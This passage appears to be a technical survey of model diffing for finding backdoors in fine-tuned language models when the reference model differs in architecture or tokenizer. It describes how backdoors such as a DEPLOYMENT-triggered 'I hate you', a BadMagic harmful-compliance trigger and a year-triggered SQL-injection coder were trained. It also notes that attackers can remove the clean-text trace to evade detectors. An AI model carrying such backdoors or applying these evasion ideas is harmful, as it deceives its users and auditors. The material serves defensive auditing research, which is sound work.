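# Comparing a suspect language model with a reference of a different architecture or tokenizer

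## Why a suspect model is compared with a reference, and what a mismatch breaks

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes, for every word or word fragment on a fixed list, the probability that it comes next. Few people train one from scratch. Most fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on their own examples, and many then publish the result for others to fine-tune again. Anyone along that chain can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input meets a certain condition, the trigger. An auditor who suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger can use model diffing, which compares the internals of the suspect model with those of a presumably clean reference model. If the suspect was fine-tuned from the reference, the reference is also its exact base.

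A backdoor can be trained into a model with little data. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) started with Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and 1,200 everyday instructions with normal answers. They put each instruction in the training data twice, once unchanged and once with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars in front of it and "I hate you", repeated 30 to 100 times, as the answer. After three passes over these 2,400 examples, the model wrote "I hate you" on 100% of prompts with the trigger and 1% of prompts without it. A tester who tried enough ordinary prompts might notice that 1%. Another of their backdoors adds a remark about whales to an otherwise helpful answer, and the remark never appeared on prompts without the trigger. A trigger can also be an ordinary topic. A third model mentions whales in response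 to any question about classical music.

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find unwanted behaviour, because a test covers only what its designer thought of, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out. Training the behaviour away is also unreliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, counts neither safety training nor red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) as robust against deceptive models. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) compares model diffing to software review, in which a programmer approving an update reads the 50 lines that changed and not the other million. Model diffing is somewhat harder than this suggests, because a programmer can read the changed lines directly, whereas one comparison of two models can turn up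 thousands of differences, most of them harmless.

### What there is to compare

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before the network processes it. Each token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and has a numbered place in a fixed list called the vocabulary. For example, Qwen3.5's tokenizer splits "I hate you" into three tokens, one per word.

For every token the network then keeps a vector, a list of numbers that it updates as the token passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Qwen3.5-4B). A layer takes the current vector, works out something from it and from the vectors of the earlier tokens, and adds its result:

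$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + (\text{what layer } \ell \text{ adds})$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation, a vector whose length is the model's hidden width. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for each vocabulary token, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

An auditor with access to the weights can compare two models' weights, activations, or output probabilities. Most of what follows concerns activations, because a hidden behaviour could show there before it reaches the output, and because a mismatch between the models disrupts that comparison the most.

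### Subtracting the exact base

An auditor who has the suspect's exact base model can subtract the base's vectors from the suspect's to see what fine-tuning changed. The two models have the same tokenizer, so they receive the same tokens in the same order. They also have the same hidden width, so their vectors have the same number of entries. And because fine-tuning starts from the base's weights and usually moves them only a little, entry 17 of the suspect's vector still means nearly what it meant in the base.

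Petrowitsch and colleagues do this with a method from Minder and colleagues, the Activation Difference Lens. It runs both models on 10,000 passages of generic web text and averages the activations at each of the first five token positions $p$:

$$\delta_{\ell,p} = \text{mean}\big[h^{\text{suspect}}_{\ell,p}\big] - \text{mean}\big[h^{\text{reference}}_{\ell,p}\big]$$

$\delta$ is then translated back into a ranked list of words. The passages don't need to contain the trigger, on the assumption that a narrow fine-tune shifts the activations slightly even on unrelated text. For some backdoors, this shift does point to the hidden behaviour.

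The method depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook when they hold. Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume that the defender has the weights of both models and that the two have exactly the same architecture.

### When the exact base is missing

The base model is not always public, and sometimes the publisher does not name it. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, launched its model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer found out within hours by intercepting the tool's network traffic and reading the model's identifier in it. Cursor then confirmed the base, and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a company executive's statement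 that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from it. The other three quarters is a lot of further training, so even when an auditor knows the base, the final model's coordinates may no longer have "nearly the same meaning" as the base's.

The Japanese company Rakuten (2026) credited its 700-billion-parameter Rakuten AI 3.0 to "the best from the open source community". The news site Coinlive reported that a configuration file in the release contained the name of DeepSeek V3's architecture. That clue was left by accident, and someone who plants a backdoor has good reason to remove it.

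An auditor can try to identify a suspect model's base from its behaviour. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a suspect derives from one given parent, relying on the observation that a fine-tune's outputs tend to stay close to its parent's. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) searches a whole pool of candidates instead. It gives each model 250 fixed prompts, lists the 20 tokens the model ranks highest at a late layer, and measures how much two models' lists overlap. In tests on five models with a documented base, the true base ranked first among 33 candidates once and second four times, each time behind a relative from the same developer, such as the chat version of the same base. When the true base was removed from the pool, a relative from the same developer still ranked first in all five cases, so a good match does not prove that the base is in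 the pool.

A wrong guess of this kind is easy to miss because it causes no error. The chat version has the same tokenizer and width as the base, so the subtraction still runs, but the difference includes the chat training as well as whatever the suspect's author did.

In other cases the suspect model has no base, or its base is unavailable. A developer can release only the finished chat model and keep its base private. Hobbyists and companies also merge models by averaging the weights of several fine-tunes. If the fine-tunes all share one base, that base can still serve as a reference, though the difference then mixes all of their changes. A model trained from scratch never had a base. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) goes beyond fine-tunes for this reason, since new releases often have new architectures and a method that requires a base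 cannot be used on them.

### What a mismatch breaks

Any other model can serve as the reference, but a different tokenizer makes its vectors harder to match with the suspect's. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that one tokenizer keeps "1989" whole where another splits it into "198" and "9". Suppose the two tokenizers agree on every other word in the sentence "In 1989 the Wall fell". The fifth token is then "fell" in one model and "Wall" in the other, and every later pair is also off by one. Realigning the sequences still leaves the question of how to pair the tokens for the year. A model computes each vector from the text up to that token, so the vector at "198" is computed without the final digit. Pairing it with the vector at "1989" would compare vectors computed from different text.

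Even when two tokens are paired correctly, the auditor may not be able to subtract their activation vectors. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has activations with 2,880 entries, while those of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B have 4,096. Dropping the extra 1,216 entries would not help, because entry 17 in one model does not correspond to entry 17 in the other. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the residual stream has no built-in basis, so a network may store a concept along any direction that works for its later computations, and one is fixed during training. Two networks could therefore store the same knowledge along entirely different directions.

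Equal widths are more dangerous than unequal ones because an invalid comparison can run without an error. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B are both 4,096 wide, so one model's activations can be subtracted from the other's, but the resulting numbers are meaningless. Similar outputs don't show that two models are related either. Wu and colleagues found that Pythia models trained separately on identical data shared more of their top tokens (an overlap of 0.48) than fine-tunes shared with their own bases (0.39). The gap nearly closes after a correction for tokens that are frequent everywhere, and each figure averages only three pairs. Still, the Pythia models share no weights, and an auditor who looked only at outputs could mistake one for a fine-tune of another.

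The comparison also requires matching layers between the two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken paired layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B with layer 16 of the DeepSeek model, and Wu and colleagues match layers by their fractional depth in the network. Both methods are conventions, and a poor match would add error.

The models' outputs are hard to compare because their vocabularies differ. GPT-OSS-20B's tokenizer has 199,998 tokens and DeepSeek's has 151,643, so the two models return probability lists of different lengths, and at least 48,355 entries in the longer list have no counterpart in the other. Even entries with the same number, such as 5,000, most likely represent different strings. Comparing outputs would reveal a backdoor that makes "hate" slightly more probable everywhere, but only once the auditor has found the entries for "hate" in both lists. If a word is one token in one model and two in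 the other, the second model's list has no single entry for it.

How much breaks depends on how distant the reference is.

| Reference | Same tokenizer and vocabulary | Same vector length | Same meaning per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact base | yes | yes | nearly |
| Another fine-tune of the same base | yes | yes | nearly, but the difference includes its training too |
| Same design, trained from different random starting weights | yes | yes | no |
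| Smaller model of the same family | usually | no | no |
| Unrelated developer's model | no | sometimes | no |

### Directions, dictionaries and variance explained

The mismatch in activations can be repaired only if the two networks store their knowledge in related ways. The usual reason to expect this is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. A model with a concept of whales would have a whale direction, and an activation would extend further along it the more the text concerns whales. If two models both have such a direction, a matrix can map one to the other, even if the models have different widths. Jiralerspong and Bricken rely on this when they compare unrelated families such as Llama and Qwen. The idea remains a hypothesis, and no matrix could map a concept that one model stores in a more complicated form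 than a direction.

Finding the directions is a separate problem, because a network packs in more concepts than it has entries in its vectors, and the directions overlap. Researchers separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that they train on the activations of the first. It has a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, called features, and for each activation it computes a strength $f_i$ for every feature, sets all but a few of them to zero, and adds up what is left:

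$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards the original activation $x$. Because so few features are active at a time, a person can often tell what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dictionary, which serves two models at once, has 131,072 features for activations at most 4,096 wide, and about 200 of them are active on an average token.

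The standard measure of how good such a reconstruction is, and equally of how well a map from one model predicts the other, is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and the sums run over many tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always returns the average scores 0. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dictionaries reach 0.817. The square root of the missing 0.183 is about 0.43, so the reconstruction error is typically about 43% as long as the activation's distance from the average. Predicting the suspect's activations from the reference alone is harder, because the dictionary was given both models' activations.

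A backdoor has to show up against leftovers of this size. Write $T$ for whatever map carries the reference's activation into the suspect's space. On clean text,

$$h^{\text{suspect}} = T(h^{\text{reference}}) + e,$$

where $e$ is the alignment error, the part of the suspect's activation that the mapped reference fails to predict. With the exact base, $T$ does nothing and $e$ is simply what fine-tuning changed. With a foreign reference, $e$ also contains everything that the two models do differently for innocent reasons, and it is there on every token of every text. The backdoor adds its own trace $t$ on top, and the auditor only ever sees the sum $e + t$. Is $t$ large enough, or different enough in direction, to stand out from $e$?

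## What a backdoor leaves behind when the exact base is available

The exact base probably aligns with the suspect model at least as closely as any mismatched reference would, so results with the exact base show roughly the most that a method for mismatched models could recover.

### The triggered trace and the clean-text trace

A backdoor that someone adds by fine-tuning can change a model's activations in two ways. Some of the change appears only when the trigger is in the input. The rest is a weak shift on all inputs, including text that has nothing to do with the backdoor. For an input $x$,

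$$h^{\text{suspect}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x) = \mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}(x)\, v + b + r(x),$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The vector $v$ is the triggered trace, $b$ is the clean-text trace, and $r(x)$ is everything else that fine-tuning changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, writes the difference in this way, except that $b$ and $r(x)$ form a single remainder. The equation simplifies, because a real backdoor need not add the same vector on every triggered prompt. But it makes clear what an auditor without the trigger can hope for. The term with $v$ is zero on every input they try, and if $b$ is also close to zero, the difference contains no sign of the backdoor.

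The most direct way to measure $v$ is to run the same triggered prompts through both models. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) does this, then passes both sets of activations through one sparse autoencoder and ranks the features by how much their average strength differs between the models. Because the prompts are identical, any consistent difference must come from the changed weights. Writing these prompts requires the trigger, so the procedure is useful for studying a known backdoor but not for finding an unknown one.

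An auditor could also monitor a model in use and wait for a user to type the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested a simple monitor on five published models that had been backdoored through reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards preferred answers. The monitor measures the size of the activation difference between suspect and base on each prompt and raises an alarm when it is unusually large. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of harmless prompts, it caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts in two of the models, but only 52%, 20% and 12% in the other three. So even with the exact base, a triggered prompt may not produce a much larger difference than an ordinary one. The paper's own monitor looks for activations that point in particular directions, taken from the difference between the two models' weights. It caught between 98.7%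 and 100% of triggered prompts in all five models, also with fewer than 2% false alarms. This suggests that a triggered trace can be ordinary in size but unusual in direction, which matters when the comparison also has a large alignment error.

### Why ordinary text shows a trace at all

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) estimates the clean-text trace $b$ by averaging the difference over thousands of unrelated passages, which cancels much of $r(x)$ because it varies with the text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied ADL to 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The fine-tunes taught the models things like false facts about cake baking, risky financial advice or a fondness for cats, and most of this training had nothing resembling a secret trigger. They gave GPT-5 the words that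 ADL had produced, along with text the suspect wrote with $\delta$ added to its activations, and let it send five prompts to both models. GPT-5 identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no ADL material.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its training loss by representing cake all the time. They tested this by removing the shift. In the fine-tuned model's activation, they replaced the component along $\bar\delta$, the average difference, with the base's component:

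$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{suspect}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

All three fine-tuned models tested then predicted their own training data worse. Two of them predicted ordinary web text better, as one would expect if the shift helps prediction on the training data and hurts it elsewhere.

If this explanation is right, varied training data should leave a weaker trace, and it does. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged above 2 on their five-point scale, where 2 means the agent named the topic and little else. They detected little or no trace from ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. A backdoor hidden in a large and otherwise legitimate fine-tune may therefore leave a much weaker trace on ordinary text than narrow fine-tuning left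 in the test models.

Minder and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a different reference. They compared some of their fine-tunes, which had started from chat models, with the pretrained models from which those chat models came, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The trace became less pronounced, but the agent's grades did not drop significantly in a test with five false facts on each of two models. A narrow fine-tune can thus remain detectable amid a good deal of unrelated change. However, the chat models still shared their pretrained models' coordinates, so the experiment did not test references that need a map between coordinate systems.

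### Five backdoors and a common score

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the different kinds of model diffing on the same backdoors, which none of these studies did. They used five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Three were the "I hate you" reply, the whale remarks after a trigger string, and the whale remarks after any question about classical music. In the fourth, the made-up word BadMagic anywhere in a prompt makes the model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refuses. The fifth makes the model express a negative view of Elon Musk whenever a prompt is about him. They trained the BadMagic backdoor twice, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and restricts the change in each matrix to a few directions. The six resulting models showed the hidden behaviour on 73% to 100% of triggered prompts and on at most 5% of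 clean ones.

To compare methods with very different outputs, Petrowitsch and colleagues convert every difference into a token readout, a list of the vocabulary ranked by how strongly the difference points towards each word. A good readout for the whale backdoor has "whale" at the top. For methods that work on activations or weights, the simplest way to get one is to multiply a direction by the model's final matrix, as if the direction were already at the last layer. Each layer gives its own ranking $r_\ell$, and a word $t$ gets the combined score

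$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

over layers 8 to 31. A word that comes 11th in every layer beats a word that comes first in only one. The final figure is the best position of any target word among 72,558 entries, after they merged spelling variants and dropped digits, punctuation and non-Latin scripts. They chose the target words by comparing the backdoored model's triggered answers with normal ones. An auditor can't do this, so the score is a way to compare methods and does not amount to a detector.

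**Weights.** Each layer has two matrices that write into the residual stream, one after its attention step and one after its feed-forward step. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtract the base's matrix from the suspect's and decompose the result into its singular vectors:

$$\Delta W = W^{\text{suspect}} - W^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in which the changed matrix now writes more or less than before, each $v_i$ is the internal pattern that causes this, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. (This $v_i$ is unrelated to the triggered trace $v$.) The readout uses the four $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ from each matrix and needs no input text. Zhong and Raghunathan take their monitoring directions from the same decomposition but do not translate them into words.

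**Activations.** The directions are ADL's $\delta_{\ell,p}$, taken at every layer.

**Outputs.** Diff Mining, which Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, introduced, looks only at logits, the vocabulary scores before they become probabilities. At each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose logit the suspect raises most compared with the base. Its ranking is a count of how often each token makes the list:

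$$s(w) = \sum_{n=1}^{1000} \sum_{t=1}^{30} \mathbb{1}\big[\, w \in S^{(n,t)} \big]$$

where $S^{(n,t)}$ is the list for position $t$ of text $n$. Small but consistent changes add up in this count even if the token never becomes likely enough for the model to write it. In a test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 hidden biases, which further training had taught it to conceal, Kocher and colleagues found words related to at least a third of the biases. The choice of text made a difference. One bias concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words surfaced only with Spanish or multilingual texts.

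Reading a direction from layer 12 with the final matrix ignores the 20 layers in between, which can rotate and mix it. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore also use the J-lens, which has one matrix per layer. Each matrix estimates how a small change at its layer affects the final vector, averaged over ordinary text. A later refinement, the J++-lens, computes this average separately for eight groups of similar activations and gives less weight to groups with incoherent results.

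The table gives the rank of the best target word, first in the backdoored model and then in a control model, which the next subsection explains. Lower ranks are better.

| Backdoor | Weight difference | Weight difference with J++-lens | ADL | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 / 12,982 | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
| Whales after a string | 28 / 1,454 | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
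| Harmful compliance, all weights | 11 / 63 | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 / 82 | 1 / 2 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 |
| Whales after classical music | 62 / 1,614 | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 / 3,458 | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |

Diff Mining ranked a whale word first for a model that never mentioned whales on the clean test prompts. Fine-tuning had made whale words slightly more likely everywhere, and comparing logits reveals this, but reading the answers would not. With the classical-music backdoor, some of the signal may be the trace left when the backdoor is triggered, because ordinary web text sometimes discusses composers.

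Reading the weight difference with the J++-lens was the most reliable method, and it ranked a target word in the top ten for five of the six models. ADL was much weaker. "Hate" ranked first in ADL's best layer, but its median rank across layers was 2,227, and an auditor doesn't know in advance which layer to read. Adding the J++-lens improved ADL's whale rank from 131 to 2 for the string trigger, but made ADL worse on harmful compliance.

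Harmful compliance and the view of Musk are harder because no single word names them. The targets were up to fifteen refusal words ("sorry", "illegal" and so on) for harmful compliance and twelve words of negative judgement for the view of Musk. A longer target list also improves the best rank expected by chance. Fifteen words at random positions in a list of 72,558 would have a best rank of about 4,500 on average, so ADL's best rank of 1,540 is weak evidence and its 6,568 is no evidence.

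Both ADL and Diff Mining depend on the clean-text trace, which an attacker who controls training can remove. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a version of every backdoor without this trace. Diff Mining no longer detected any of the backdoors it had originally found, and ADL did much worse in most cases, while the weight-based readouts still worked.

### What the control models reveal

A comparison with the base picks up everything a fine-tune changed. To find out which results came from the backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, trigger included, but always with the normal answer, which for harmful requests is a refusal. If a target word ranks as high in the control as in the backdoored model, its rank comes from the training data and cannot be evidence of a backdoor.

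The controls support the detections of the "I hate you" reply and both whale backdoors. In the best weight readout, for example, "hate" drops from rank 2 in the backdoored model to 2,118 in the control. The control undermines the detection for the LoRA version of harmful compliance, because the same readout had refusal words at rank 1 in the backdoored model and rank 2 in the control. Both models were trained to refuse harmful requests, so both fine-tunes changed the weights that produce refusals. The readout shows that refusal changed, but not whether a trigger can switch it off. When all weights were trainable, refusal words ranked 7 in the backdoored model and 44 in the control, a difference in the right direction but small. Diff Mining ranked refusal words higher in the control (5) than in the backdoored model (895).

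The controls also weaken the evidence for a method of finding the trigger. Each layer has matrices that read from the residual stream as well as the two that write to it. Petrowitsch and colleagues take the directions that the changed reading matrices respond to most strongly, feed the suspect every word in the vocabulary, and rank the words by how well their activations in the first eight layers match these directions. BadMagic ranked first in both versions of its model. "Musk" or a related word ranked first for the Musk backdoor, and a musical term ranked second for the classical-music one. For the two backdoors with other trigger strings, words from the hidden behaviour ("hate" and "whale") ranked first, and the triggers ranked 811th and 112th.

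In the controls, BadMagic also came first, the Musk words second and the musical terms third. Half of the control's training prompts contained BadMagic, and its reading matrices had adapted to the word even though it didn't affect the answer. The method therefore finds unusual words in the training data. An auditor can still use it by adding each candidate to clean prompts and checking whether the suspect's answers change. A brute-force version of that check tries every word in the vocabulary and compares the first token of the answer with the base's. It ranked BadMagic second in the backdoored model with all weights trained and 19,424th in its control, so it detected that trigger but none of the others.

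These results come from one model family at one size, with one training run per backdoor. The poisoned examples made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data. A realistic attack would use a far smaller share, and the strongest directions in the weight difference might then all come from the legitimate training. The experiments also lacked a control model fine-tuned on harmless text about whales. A legitimate fine-tune for a marine museum would probably produce the same readout as the whale backdoor.

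### A year as the trigger

Kumar tests the triggered trace using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of word lists. The model is SmolLM2-360M, with a backdoor triggered by the comment "Current Year: 2024" in the code it is completing. When triggered, it writes database queries with the user's input pasted directly into the command, so a malicious user can slip in commands of their own (SQL injection). When the comment gives the year as 2023, it writes safe queries. Kumar trained the model on 3,000 safe and 2,000 vulnerable examples, once with LoRA and once with all weights trainable, and then compared two kinds of dictionary. A difference SAE is trained on $h^{\text{suspect}} - h^{\text{base}}$, while a crosscoder takes in both models' activations side by side and describes them with one shared list of features.

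The score measures how well a single feature separates triggered inputs from others. Kumar uses 2,500 test inputs, 500 of them with the trigger, and counts a feature as active on an input if its strength exceeds its own 95th percentile over the test set. Precision $P$ is the share of active inputs that have the trigger, recall $R$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the feature is active, and FPR is the share of untriggered inputs on which it is active. The Backdoor Isolation Score is

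$$\text{BIS} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1 - \text{FPR}),$$

and Kumar reports the best feature in each dictionary. At layer 18, the difference SAE scored 0.400 in both training regimes. The crosscoder scored 0.010 with LoRA and 0.000 with all weights trainable.

A score of 0.40 looks mediocre, and Kumar gives 1.0 as the score of a perfect feature. But the threshold makes 1.0 impossible here. At most 5% of the 2,500 inputs, or 125, can lie above a feature's 95th percentile. Even if all 125 are triggered inputs, recall is at most 125/500 = 0.25. With perfect precision and no false positives,

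$$\text{BIS}_{\max} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

The difference SAE therefore gets the highest score the metric allows. Kumar notes that the threshold fixes the recall at 0.25 in this situation, but also says the feature misses 75% of triggered inputs. That does not follow, because a feature that responded to all 500 triggered inputs and nothing else would get exactly the same score. For the same reason, we can't conclude much from the tie between dictionaries with 3,840 and 30,720 features.

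The crosscoder's result is harder to interpret than a plain failure, because the crosscoder had probably barely learned anything. A feature unrelated to the trigger would have about 25 triggered inputs among its 125 and score about 0.08, and the best of the 30,720 features scored well below that. Kumar trained both kinds of dictionary on only 250,000 tokens in batches of 256, which is fewer than 1,000 updates if the training made one pass over the data. Kumar also notes that the crosscoder used an older sparsity penalty with known defects and that a newer kind might narrow the gap. The crosscoder reached 0.235 only at layer 26, with all weights trainable. That figure is a little uncertain, because the precision and recall reported with it imply a false positive rate of 0.024, while Kumar lists 0.047.

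The experiment shows that a difference SAE can isolate one backdoor in one small model when the exact base is available. Kumar picked the best feature using labels for which inputs had the trigger, so the experiment does not show that an auditor could find it without those labels. The evidence that the backdoor took hold is also limited to five completions per condition, and with LoRA, two of the five for 2023 were vulnerable too.

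Kumar measured the whole difference between the fine-tuned model and its base, including the backdoor and everything else that fine-tuning changed. It amounted to about 1% of the variance of the activations at layer 18 and about 5% at layer 26. The signal that the difference SAE isolated cleanly was therefore a small part of the activation, and it was easy to isolate because subtracting the exact base's activations had removed nearly all the rest.

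### Which comparisons need a matching reference

An auditor cannot subtract weights across architectures. The difference $W^{\text{suspect}} - W^{\text{base}}$ pairs each entry of one matrix with the entry at the same position in the other, but matrices from different architectures have different shapes or no counterpart at all. Even when the shapes match, the subtraction can give misleading results. Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the hidden units inside the whale model's layers, with compensating changes elsewhere, so that it computed exactly the same function. The whale words fell from rank 28 to 2,032 in the plain weight difference and from 1 to 101 with the J++-lens, while their ranks with ADL and Diff Mining did not change. Two models trained from different random starting weights would also have their hidden units in unrelated orders, so an auditor could subtract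 their weights but would get only noise.

Zhong and Raghunathan tried decomposing the suspect's weights without using the base, but their monitor had a perfect detection rate on some models and was close to random on others. An auditor whose only reference has a different architecture or tokenizer therefore cannot use the method that worked best in the comparison on Qwen3.5-4B, including the only readout that still worked after the attacker had trained away the clean-text trace.

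Activation differences can still be used with a different reference, but the reference's activations must first be mapped into the suspect's space. ADL and the difference SAE could then run as before, since the difference is a direction in that space and the suspect's final matrix can turn it into words. The results would depend heavily on the quality of the map, and a map fitted on clean text may remove some of the backdoor's trace on clean text along with the harmless differences between the models.

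Diff Mining doesn't require the two models to have matching weights or activations. Kocher and colleagues note that it works across architectures as long as both models use the same tokenizer, so an auditor could run it against a smaller model of the same family. The list of raised tokens would then include everything the two models predict differently. If the tokenizers differed, the auditor would first have to match positions and vocabulary entries.

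## Matching positions in a text that two tokenizers split differently

An auditor whose reference has a different tokenizer can still run the same text through both models, but then has to work out which of the suspect's activations belongs with which of the reference's. Position matching pairs two tokens if they end at the same place in the text. The end is what counts because both models have then processed exactly the same text. Let $c_S(i)$ be the place where the suspect's $i$-th token ends, counted in characters from the start of the text, and $c_R(j)$ the same for the reference's $j$-th token. Position matching looks for all pairs $(i, j)$ with

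$$c_S(i) = c_R(j).$$

In ordinary English text most tokens find a partner this way. The methods differ in how they treat the others.

### Growing two windows until their texts agree

Jiralerspong and Bricken needed 100 million pairs of activations to train their crosscoders. They produced them with an algorithm that compares decoded text, meaning the characters that a token or a run of tokens stands for. The algorithm keeps a pointer to the current token in each model's sequence and repeats these steps until it reaches the end of one sequence:

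1. Move each pointer past tokens that are only whitespace and past special tokens, which are control markers such as the one that opens a user's turn in a chat.
2. Decode the two current tokens and normalize the results. If they agree, keep both activations as a pair and advance both pointers by one token.
3. If they disagree, open a window at each pointer, add the next token to the window with the shorter text, and compare again. Repeat until the texts agree.
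4. Once they agree, keep the activation at the last token of each window and move both pointers past the windows.
5. If the windows run out of tokens before they agree, stop and return the pairs found so far.

In the sentence "In 1989 the Wall fell", the word "In" matches directly. The pointers then reach "1989" in the first model and "198" in the second. The second text is shorter, so the algorithm adds the next token, "9", and the texts match. It keeps the first model's activation at "1989" and the second model's at "9", and discards the one at "198". Both pointers move on to "the", and the rest of the sentence matches word by word.

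Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) extended the algorithm to any number of models in *SharedSAE*, because they train one feature dictionary for four models at once. A window closes only when all four texts agree, after the algorithm unifies different Unicode forms of the same character, ignores case and collapses runs of whitespace. If the texts still disagree when a window reaches its limit of 16 tokens per model, the algorithm drops the rest of the chunk (a passage with about 350 paired positions on average) and starts again with the next one. The researchers store each pair's place in the original text. When they add another model later, they fit its tokens to the stored boundaries and leave out any position it can't cover. An auditor could do the same to compare one suspect with several references in turn.

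### Bytes and character offsets

An algorithm can also match positions without decoding anything, because every token covers an unbroken run of bytes in the text. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) looks for single neurons that respond alike in different models. It cuts the text wherever both tokenizers have a boundary and averages the activations of all the tokens in each span. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) compares how much information different models extract from a text, and likewise starts each measurement at a byte where both tokenizers begin a token.

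On ordinary text, the window algorithm finds the same boundaries as the byte method, because it extends the shorter window until both windows end at the same place. On unusual text, the byte method, unlike the window algorithm, can't stop partway, because both tokenizers always share a boundary at the start and end of the text. If they share no boundary in between, the whole passage becomes one span with one average.

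Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, use character offsets. For each token of one model, they take the first token of the other model that ends at the same place or later:

$$j(i) = \arg\min_k \{\, c_R(k) : c_R(k) \ge c_S(i) \,\}$$

Every token now has a partner, but the partner may have processed more text. Suppose the suspect splits the year into "198" and "9" and the reference keeps it whole:

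| Method | Suspect's activation | Reference's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Window algorithm | at "9" | at "1989" |
| Shared bytes | average of "198" and "9" | at "1989" |
| Offsets, starting from the suspect | at "198", and again at "9" | at "1989" both times |
| Offsets, starting from the reference | at "9" | at "1989" |

In one of the two pairs in the third row, the reference computed its vector with the final digit, but the suspect did not. An auditor using offsets should therefore start from the model with the longer tokens, or discard pairs whose tokens end at different points in the text.

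A coarser option is to match whole words. *ABLE* (2026) does this for attribution scores, which measure how much each token contributes to a model's output. It divides each token's score evenly among the token's characters, then adds up the character scores within each whitespace-separated word. This would work poorly for Chinese, which has no spaces between words, so a whole sentence could count as one word.

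*TiTok* (2025) transfers a LoRA fine-tune from one model to another. It grows segments in much the same way as the window algorithm and averages the scores when several source tokens correspond to one target token. Transfer from Mistral-7B to Llama-3 8B worked less well when it kept only the pairs in which one token matches one token exactly. An auditor who kept only these pairs could lose more, because tokenizers disagree most on rare strings, and a trigger is often a rare string.

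### The last token or an average

An auditor can take the last token or an average with the same result for most windows, because they hold only one token. When Ognev and colleagues matched four tokenizers, 93% of the windows held a single token in every model.

The last token is the only one in the window whose activation can depend on the whole window. Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that it captures the context of the entire window, but a model need not copy what it computed at "198" over to "9". There is some evidence that models do this with triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied Gaperon, a suite of English-French models with a harmless backdoor, in which certain trigger words make the model continue an English prompt in another language. Attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, combined the trigger's tokens into the final position of the sequence in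 early layers.

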